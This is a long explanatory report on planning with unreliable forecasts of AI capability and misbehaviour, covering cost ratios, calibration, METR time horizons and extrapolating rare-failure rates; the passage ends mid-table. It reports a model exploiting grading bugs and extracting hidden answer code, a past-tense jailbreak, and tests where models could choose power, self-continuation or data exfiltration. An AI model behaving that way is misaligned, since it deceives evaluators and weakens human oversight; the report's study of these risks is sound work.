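# Planning under unreliable forecasts of AI capability and misbehaviour when errors have unequal costs

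## The parts of the decision and what makes a forecast unreliable

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, often have to choose precautions before anyone knows what a new system can do or how it will behave. They base these choices on unreliable forecasts. Researchers in decision theory, statistics and operational research have long studied how to plan with such forecasts in weather forecasting, medicine and water supply. Planning is harder for AI because the forecasts have short track records and because the losses from the two possible mistakes, preparing for a danger that never comes and ignoring one that does, may differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

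In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Companies face it too. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Forecasts are also now part of regulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has yet reached, which they may give as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

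### A release decision

The simple example used throughout is a developer who has trained a model and must decide, before release, whether to apply safeguards. The safeguards cost 1 unit whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without them costs 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the safeguards work completely. These figures, and all others in the worked examples that have no named source, are made up for illustration.

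| Action | Model is dangerous | Model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Apply safeguards | 1 | 1 (false alarm) |
| Release without safeguards | 100 (miss) | 0 |

The rows of the table are the actions the developer can take, the columns are the outcomes, which the developer does not control, and each cell holds a cost. A forecast gives each outcome a probability. It may come from a person, a committee, a statistical model or another AI system. The term "scenario generator" covers all of these, whether or not they attach probabilities to the futures they produce. A false alarm means acting against a danger that does not exist, and costs 1. A miss means failing to act against a danger that does exist, and costs 100. The cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, which here is 100.

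The expected cost of an action is its average cost, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If the forecast is a 3 percent chance of danger, release without safeguards has an expected cost of 0.03 × 100 = 3. Safeguards cost 1, so the developer should apply them. At 0.5 percent, release without safeguards has an expected cost of only 0.5, so the developer should not apply them. The two actions break even at 1 percent. Regret is the cost of the chosen action minus the cost of the action that would have been best, calculated once the outcome is known. A false alarm has a regret of 1, and a miss has a regret of 100 − 1 = 99, because the safeguards would have cost 1. Good decisions often lead to regret. If the true probability of danger is 3 percent, applying safeguards is the right decision even though it leads to regret 97 times in 100.

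Dividing the table into two columns is itself a choice. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that formal decision theory starts from a finished table and offers little guidance on how to draw one. He describes a stylised study of the Boston area's water supply in which the analysts divided future climates into two states, one where the existing reservoirs meet demand with 95 percent reliability and one where they do not. Forecasters can make credible claims about two broad states more easily than about many narrow ones, but the "too dry" state then includes both mild and severe droughts. The "dangerous" column here also covers very different harms, and the 100 in the table is at best an average over them.

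### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10 percent probability happens. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write this condition as E[y | p = v] = v for every value v the forecaster uses, where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Miscalibration is any gap between the two sides of the equation. A planner who has only a calibrated forecast to go on can do no better than treat its probabilities as the true ones and pick the action with the lower expected cost.

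Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds. It applies to a series of forecasts, not to a single one. Gopalan and Hu note that two calibrated forecasters may give 60 percent and 30 percent chances of rain on the same day, because they group the days differently. A forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is perfectly calibrated but tells the planner almost nothing.

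The base-rate forecaster lacks sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define sharpness as the concentration of the forecasts, which for a yes-or-no event means probabilities close to 0 or 1. Unlike calibration, sharpness doesn't depend on what happens, so anyone can achieve it by giving extreme probabilities, even without good evidence. Among calibrated forecasters, however, sharper is better, and *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives a proof that the sharpest calibrated forecasts have the lowest loss.

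In the running case, suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The base-rate forecaster gives every model a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, so the developer applies safeguards to all of them, at a total cost of 1,000. A second forecaster, also calibrated, gives 9 percent to 200 of the models (18 of which are dangerous) and 0.25 percent to the other 800 (2 of which are dangerous). The developer now safeguards only the 200, which costs 200, and the two dangerous models it misses cost another 200, for a total of 400.

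A forecaster who is calibrated on average can also be unreliable on individual questions. Gopalan and Hu describe a medical predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but wrong for a small group of patients with a particular history. An AI planner could likewise rely on a forecaster who has a good record on ordinary questions about benchmarks and release dates but is badly off on the few questions about catastrophe. Gneiting and colleagues simulate a forecaster who hands each task at random to one of three students. One student aims too high, one aims too low, and one overstates the uncertainty. Over 10,000 forecasts, the standard calibration check gives a nearly perfect result, although no single forecast was right.

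### Four faults

Forecasts go wrong in different ways, and the remedies differ.

Steady bias is an error that leans the same way every time, so a planner who knows its size can subtract it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. This is a single-author preprint about models that have since been replaced, and the sizes will not carry over to current ones, but the direction still matters. A bias towards "yes" overstates the danger if the question is whether a model is dangerous and understates it if the question is whether the model is safe. In the running case, understating the danger is the worse error, because a forecaster who states 0.5 percent when the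 frequency is 1.5 percent leads the developer to forgo safeguards that were worth buying.

Overconfidence is a different pattern, in which the stated probabilities are too extreme at both ends. For example, events given a 99 percent chance happen 90 percent of the time, and events given a 1 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time. (Spiro also reports "overconfidence" in the middle of the scale, where events that the models put near 50 percent happened less often than that. By the definition used here, this is more of the same bias.) With a cost ratio of 100, the harm comes from errors at the low end. A developer would use safeguards whether the chance of danger was 99 percent or 90 percent. But a developer who is told that the chance is 0.5 percent, when 5 percent of the models are dangerous, will skip the safeguards and lose an average of 5 units per model instead of 1. Overconfidence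 can also do harm before anyone compares costs. Helgeson warns that planners who design their options around the most likely futures, using projections that understate the uncertainty, end up comparing too narrow a set of options.

Missing scenarios are futures that the forecaster has given no probability because nobody thought of them. Suppose that an analyst gives 0.3 percent to danger through help with weapons and 0.4 percent to danger through cyberattack, adds them, and reports 0.7 percent. If there is a third route with a probability of 1 percent, the developer should have applied safeguards, but estimating the first two figures more carefully would not have revealed it. Bengio and colleagues say that tests before release cannot anticipate every way in which a system may fail. They give the example of researchers who got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the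 past tense.

Shared error is the fault that a planner is most likely to mistake for reassurance, because it makes forecasts agree. Averaging works because independent errors cancel, but collecting more forecasts does not remove errors that come from the same model, training data or extrapolated trend. If five teams extend one trend line and the trend breaks, all five will be wrong together. Spiro found that the errors of the three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the usual formula for averages, k forecasts of equal quality whose errors have a correlation r are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth only 1.3.

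That calculation probably overstates the problem. Spiro measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so an event that surprises everyone raises the correlation even if the models reason independently. But evidence from outside forecasting also suggests that models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test on legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that erred tended to choose the same wrong option and outvoted those that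 were right.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

How much a planner can do with a forecast depends on how trustworthy its probabilities are. Under risk, the planner trusts a single set of probabilities. The developer accepts the 2 percent estimate, compares 2 with 1, and applies the safeguards.

Under ambiguity, there are several plausible sets of probabilities and no good reason to choose one over the others. If three competent teams estimate the probability of danger at 0.5, 2 and 4 percent, the expected cost of release without safeguards is 0.5, 2 or 4. Because one of these values is below 1 and the others are above it, the rule of choosing the lowest expected cost gives no single answer. Helgeson surveys decision rules that represent beliefs this way, as a set of probability functions. Some of these rules also weight the functions in the set.

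Deep uncertainty, in Helgeson's account, covers situations where decision makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the available actions, their results or the value of those results. The developer's advisers might dispute whether the safeguards work at all, or whether the loss is 100 or 100,000. Averaging the teams' percentages would not resolve such disputes.

These faults affect whether a planner faces risk, ambiguity or deep uncertainty. If a forecast has a steady bias of known size, the planner can correct for it and is left with risk. Shared error makes ambiguity look like risk, because five forecasts from one source agree closely. A planner who suspects that whole scenarios are missing is at least partly in deep uncertainty, however precise the forecast is.

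### Why rare events are hard to check

A forecaster's record is the obvious place to check reliability, but it provides almost no evidence about the dangers that matter most. If an event has a true rate q and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 percent and solving for q gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So when no event has occurred in n cases, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, for n above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons who boasted of having had no complications.

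If a forecaster gives each of a series of releases a 1 percent chance of an event, some 150 releases must pass without one to exclude a true rate of 2 percent. That would take fifteen years for a developer with ten comparable releases a year. After the first year without an event, the upper bound on the true rate would still be 26 percent (from the exact formula, since ten cases are too few for the shortcut). Even a perfectly accurate forecaster would usually fail this test, because at a true rate of 1 percent, 150 releases pass without an event only 22 percent of the time. A single event raises the number of releases required to nearly 240. Pooling these forecasts with thousands of everyday ones makes the sample larger, but the check then mostly tests the everyday ones.

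Even these numbers make the record look better than it is, because they hold only if the cases are independent and someone would have noticed the event. Successive models from one developer are not independent, since they share data, methods and blind spots. On detection, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports zero harms, and how many patients the investigators followed and for how long.

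Putting the bound into the cost calculation as if it were the best estimate is a misuse of it. In the running case, a developer who did so would apply safeguards until 300 clean cases had gone by, because only then does 3/n fall to 1 percent. The sample size alone would determine the decision, whatever else the developer knew about the models. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* states that "It is better to be candid than conservative." It warns that conservatism of this kind can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information, with the uncertainty around it.

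### What a system can do and what it will do

This report has so far used "dangerous" to mean two things. A forecast of capability concerns what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A forecast of misbehaviour concerns what the system will do, which depends on what researchers call its propensities, or tendencies to act in one way rather than another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU code has developers examine propensities as well as capabilities.

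*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models capability and propensity differently. For capability, it uses the standard model of test-taking, in which the chance of success at a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success in this model. A propensity can be too strong or too weak, so the paper multiplies a rising curve of this kind by a falling one, which gives a curve that peaks in the middle of an ideal range. Its example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The even chance of $30 has the highest expected value, at $15, but a reckless system chooses the chance of $500 and a timid one chooses the certain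 $10. In tests on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The tests used deliberately easy multiple-choice questions on traits such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, which is quite different from predicting sabotage.

In the running case, the distinction splits the forecast into two factors. If the fear is that the model will sabotage its users' work of its own accord, the probability of danger is the probability that it can do so times the probability that it will if it can. Suppose these are 20 percent and 10 percent. The product is 2 percent, and the developer applies safeguards. If the second figure should have been 2 percent, the product is 0.4 percent and the decision reverses, even though the estimate of the model's ability is still 20 percent. If the fear is misuse, the inclination is a human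 user's, and the model's capability may be enough to create the danger.

Misbehaviour also accumulates with use, because a tendency to misbehave produces incidents at some rate per task, whereas a capability is more or less either present or absent at the first attempt. The rate varies with the setting. A system that sabotages one task in a million will do so about ten times in ten million tasks. To rule out that rate using the 3/n rule, a developer would need three million independent trials without an incident, under conditions that match real use.

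## Checking forecasts of AI capability

Forecasts of what AI systems can do are easier to check than forecasts of how they will behave, because developers and outside testers measure capability with almost every major release. Most capability forecasts extend a measured trend, collect the judgement of experts or crowds, or describe a possible future in a written scenario with dated steps. Planners can check all three kinds by comparing past forecasts with what happened, but the comparison goes wrong in different ways for each.

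### Extending a trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which an AI system is predicted to have a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can work alone, and that systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

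To find the horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (Where it has no such times, it uses estimates.) An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the system's chance of success, h is its 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the same test-taking curve as in the previous section, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. METR (2026) also gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

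The choice of success rate makes a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Because the curve is symmetrical, its 20% horizon would be over 120 hours, although no task in METR's set is longer than 30 hours. A planner who wants to know whether a model could replace a team of engineers needs the 80% figure or a stricter one. For a planner worried about a criminal who can try many times and needs to succeed only once, the 20% figure is more relevant, but it has the least data behind it.

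In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised table of horizons and fitted exponential growth to three periods. The longest horizon in the table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The last two columns below extend each fit by one year from that horizon.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
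| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

After one year, the fastest fit is nearly five times as high as the slowest, although all three use overlapping data. The fit since 2024 covers the most recent progress but is based on the fewest models, and METR gives no interval for it.

An error in the starting level distorts a long-range forecast less than an error in the growth rate does. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the starting level could easily be wrong by a factor of two. That would move every later date by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time moves distant dates more than near ones, so it matters most to a planner who looks several years ahead.

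Forecasters can choose between the fits by checking which would have predicted later models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, describes one such test. The researcher made forecasts for 2026 when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month, the forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative. METR posted its first result for Opus 4.6 two months after the one for Opus 4.5. It later lowered the Opus 4.6 result to 12 hours, but even that increase over Opus 4.5 would have taken about eight months at a doubling time of 196 days. One model with a wide interval can't establish the right growth rate, but it is evidence against the slowest fit.

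Past measurements also change. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, a penalty on steep curves that had made the fitted curves too shallow and so raised the strongest models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, about a month of progress at the 89-day rate. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. In January, a new set of tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and cut that of one early GPT-4 by 57 percent. Largely because of these changes, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had timed successful human attempts for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In a post for METR (2026), one of the measure's main developers warned that many people overstate its precision.

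*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A planner who cares about the growth rate can therefore worry less about errors in those times. A second outside reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), reports that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so some of the fast growth since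 that year may reflect progress through this easier range. ErnestScribbler's test does not rule this out, because it varied the human times but not the relation between human time and difficulty.

### When the quantity can hardly be measured

All three one-year forecasts in the table are above 16 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Three planners who had each adopted one of these fits in January could not have used METR's tests to find out whose forecast was right.

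METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a capability estimate can depend on how cheating is scored. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

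The lowest and highest figures differ by more than four and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress at the fastest of the three growth rates and nearly two and a half years at the slowest. There is also no neutral way to score the attempts. Breaking into the grading software is not evidence that a model can do the task, but it does reveal a skill that someone worried about cyberattacks would want to know about.

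METR nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess a model, but a planner cannot then count the assessment as confirming the trend.

Even a clean measurement may be too imprecise to tell forecasts apart. In November 2025 METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the result on trend. GPT-5 had scored 138 minutes about three and a half months earlier. Extending GPT-5's score to November gives about 200 minutes at the slowest of the three rates and about 310 at the fastest. Both are inside the interval, so the result could not distinguish between forecasts that differ almost fivefold after a year.

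METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Expert and crowd judgement

People can consider factors that a fitted line leaves out, such as a chip shortage or a new training method. To check whether they do this well, a planner needs their forecasts of measurable quantities, recorded before the results were known. The Forecasting Research Institute collects such forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts repeatedly and also asks superforecasters, people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions. The forecasts include scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and METR's 80% time horizon. In *What Experts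 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done fairly well. Todd also judges his own forecasts from March 2025 to have been too slow.

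His comparison is one commentator's selection of forecasts from one 18-month period of fast progress. Anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would look good over that period. The comparison does suggest that a good forecasting record in one field is a poor guide to accuracy in another, since superforecasters earned their records on questions where the safest guess is often that little will change.

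Some forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. METR then examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI.

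The figure of two is uncertain. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times, so its lower end meets the top of Greenblatt's range. The underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Still, this is probably another case of experts expecting too little.

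Insiders can also overestimate progress. Infobae reports that Anthropic employees, in informal polls, estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. A planner who used the answers to forecast company-wide progress would have greatly overestimated it.

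A check of an expert panel's forecasts should cover the ranges as well as the medians. Suppose the experts give 80 percent ranges for ten benchmark scores, so about eight of the results should fall inside. If only four do, and the other six are all above their ranges, the forecasts were too low and the experts were too sure of them. Shifting every forecast upwards would correct the low forecasts but leave the ranges too narrow.

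### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system can answer thousands of forecasting questions in a day, so building a track record is much easier for a system than for a person. But the record is fair only if the questions were resolved after the system's training data ends. Otherwise, the training data may contain the answers, and a good score would not be evidence of foresight. A new model therefore starts with almost no record.

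The three models in Spiro's 2026 preprint overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Subtracting that error from a new forecast is no use for rare dangers, because it is an average over the whole scale. If a model with a 12-point bias gives a 2 percent chance of danger, the subtraction produces minus 10 percent. In the running case, the two actions break even at 1 percent, so the developer needs to know how often "yes" follows when this model's forecast is 1 or 2 percent. A few hundred everyday questions produce few forecasts that low.

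AI models' gains in other skills are not strong evidence that they have become better at forecasting. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR's November update found models weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. The models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Forecasting the effects of a new AI system is somewhat similar to both of these tasks, but METR did not test forecasting itself.

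### Written scenarios

A written scenario links many forecasts into a story, which can reveal consequences that nobody would think to ask a panel about. It is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If each of ten independent steps is 90 percent likely, the chance that all ten happen is 35 percent. A useful check therefore measures how far, and in which direction, the scenario's measurable parts were off.

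*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027 that includes many dated numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. A preliminary update in July 2026, based on more data, raised the estimate to about 75 percent, or 16 months per scenario year.

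The result depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average across categories of predictions, which gives 58 to 66 percent. Averaging across individual predictions gives more weight to categories with many predictions, and produces a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but those judgements leave more room for interpretation. Both men were assessing a scenario they helped write, although their overall verdict that it was too fast is unfavourable to them.

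By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had revised their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they used METR's estimate for Anthropic to calculate a speed-up of about 1.7 times there, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50 percent chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. He and his co-authors now all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They published quickly and allowed for errors in the modelling, and the calculation is subject to all the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If the total speed-up was 1.3 times instead of 2, the part due to AI would be only about 1.2.

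Forecasters of AI capability have been wrong in both directions. Most experts and superforecasters expected too little progress, while *AI 2027* predicted too much on most of the quantities it gave numbers for, and then too little on research acceleration. A planner who had moved every forecast towards faster progress would have improved the experts' forecasts but made much of the scenario's first year less accurate.

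### Many forecasts, few tests

A set of resolved forecasts can provide far less evidence than its size suggests. Forecasts that extend the same trend fail together, so they provide little more than one observation about it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers, engineers, businesspeople and journalists cite METR's time-horizon trend, for example, and notes that the AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs. The group's model originally used time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding.

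That trend may also rest on little data for the leading models. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on LessWrong, METR's set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that those models had reached in 2025. Dozens of published forecasts could therefore depend on how a few models did on 14 tasks.

The remedy is to look for forecasts that rest on different evidence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, did this by adding two methods to their model, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. They had become dissatisfied with the time horizon partly because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding. The three methods are not fully independent, since better coding models raise all three quantities, but a faulty set of test tasks would not make all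 of them fail.

### From benchmark scores to harm

Planners need to anticipate harm, but even a calibrated forecast of a benchmark score predicts only performance on a test. METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that systems do worse when people judge the whole result. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show systems managing far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply, and that at OpenAI the gap grew between June and October 2026. Naam made the comparison himself, using little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

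These findings suggest that benchmarks overstate practical ability, but benchmarks can also understate it. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scores rank models without showing how far apart they are. A small gain in score may mean a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The essay adds that for some achievements, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. The same applies to serious attacks, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

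In the running case, suppose that a model is dangerous only if it passes a certain benchmark, and that a reliable forecast gives it a 90 percent chance of passing. If 2 percent of the models that pass are dangerous in practice, the probability of danger is 1.8 percent and the developer should apply safeguards. If only 0.5 percent are, the probability is 0.45 percent and the developer should not. Improving the benchmark forecast from 90 to 95 percent changes neither decision. The decision depends on the share of passing models that are dangerous. Few resolved cases are available for estimating that share, and the 3/n bound implies that a short record without incidents can establish little about it.

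### A procedure for stating a range

Before relying on a capability forecast, a planner should check how similar past forecasts turned out. These should come from the same source or method, concern a similar quantity and cover a similar length of time. Someone's record of predicting benchmark scores a month ahead does not show how well they predict three years ahead. The planner should also include forgotten forecasts, because people tend to repeat the ones that were strikingly right or wrong.

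The next step is to estimate the size and direction of the errors. For forecasts of when something will happen, a convenient measure is the actual waiting time divided by the forecast waiting time. A ratio below 1 means the event came earlier than forecast. Suppose nine resolved forecasts have ratios of 0.5, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5. The median is 0.8, so events tend to come earlier than this source forecasts, though three of the nine came later.

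The planner can then turn the new forecast into a range. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 10 hours, the developer would worry at 80 hours, and the doubling time is 130 days. Reaching 80 hours would take three doublings, or 390 days. Multiplying by the median ratio gives a central estimate of 312 days, and the lowest and highest ratios give a range from 195 to 585 days. If the new case is like the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the ten places among theirs, so there is an 80 percent chance that a model reaches 80 hours within the range and a 10 percent chance that one does so before day 195.

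That 80 percent assumes nine independent tests. If all nine forecasts rested on three trends, they are closer to three independent tests, and the range between the lowest and highest of three independent results contains the next one only half the time. The planner should then widen the range or call it a 50 percent range. If some of the old outcomes are disputed, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the planner can calculate the ratios under each way of scoring them and report the widest range that results.

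## Checking forecasts of AI misbehaviour

A few hundred tasks can measure what an AI system is able to do, but they may contain no example of a rare misbehaviour. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent under the 3/n bound, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. Ruling out much lower rates this way takes millions of tests without a failure.

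Researchers have therefore looked for ways to forecast failure rates from fewer tests. One is to extrapolate from queries that almost caused a failure. Another is to replay real conversations through a new model before release and check the forecast afterwards.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models, without any tricks to get past the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful response to 74 percent when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.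 The higher figures may be somewhat inflated, because an automatic judge scored the responses and wrongly marking just one of the 10,000 as harmful would count the request as a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method estimates this probability, p, for every test query and converts it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

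ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores. A deployment of n queries should contain about one query from the top 1/n, so setting S to 1/n and solving gives the score to expect from the worst one:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The last step converts this score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The straight line is an assumption from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs. For many distributions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

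Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability p of 0.01 percent for the top query in 100 and 0.1 percent for the top query in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Because the line is straight, −ln p falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
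| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

A developer whose worst test query failed once in 1,000 attempts should expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that fails about once in 50 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on two groups of behaviours, using Claude models from 2024. For misuse, they measured whether the models would give out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For misaligned actions, they gave a model multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, keep it running or move its data elsewhere, and they varied the standing instructions it received. They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 test queries. They checked the forecasts for the worst query against up to 90,000 other queries that stood in for deployment, up to 900 times as many as in the test. They checked the forecasts for the chance of at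 least one bad output against simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, which lets ordinary queries determine the forecast for extreme ones. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
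|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
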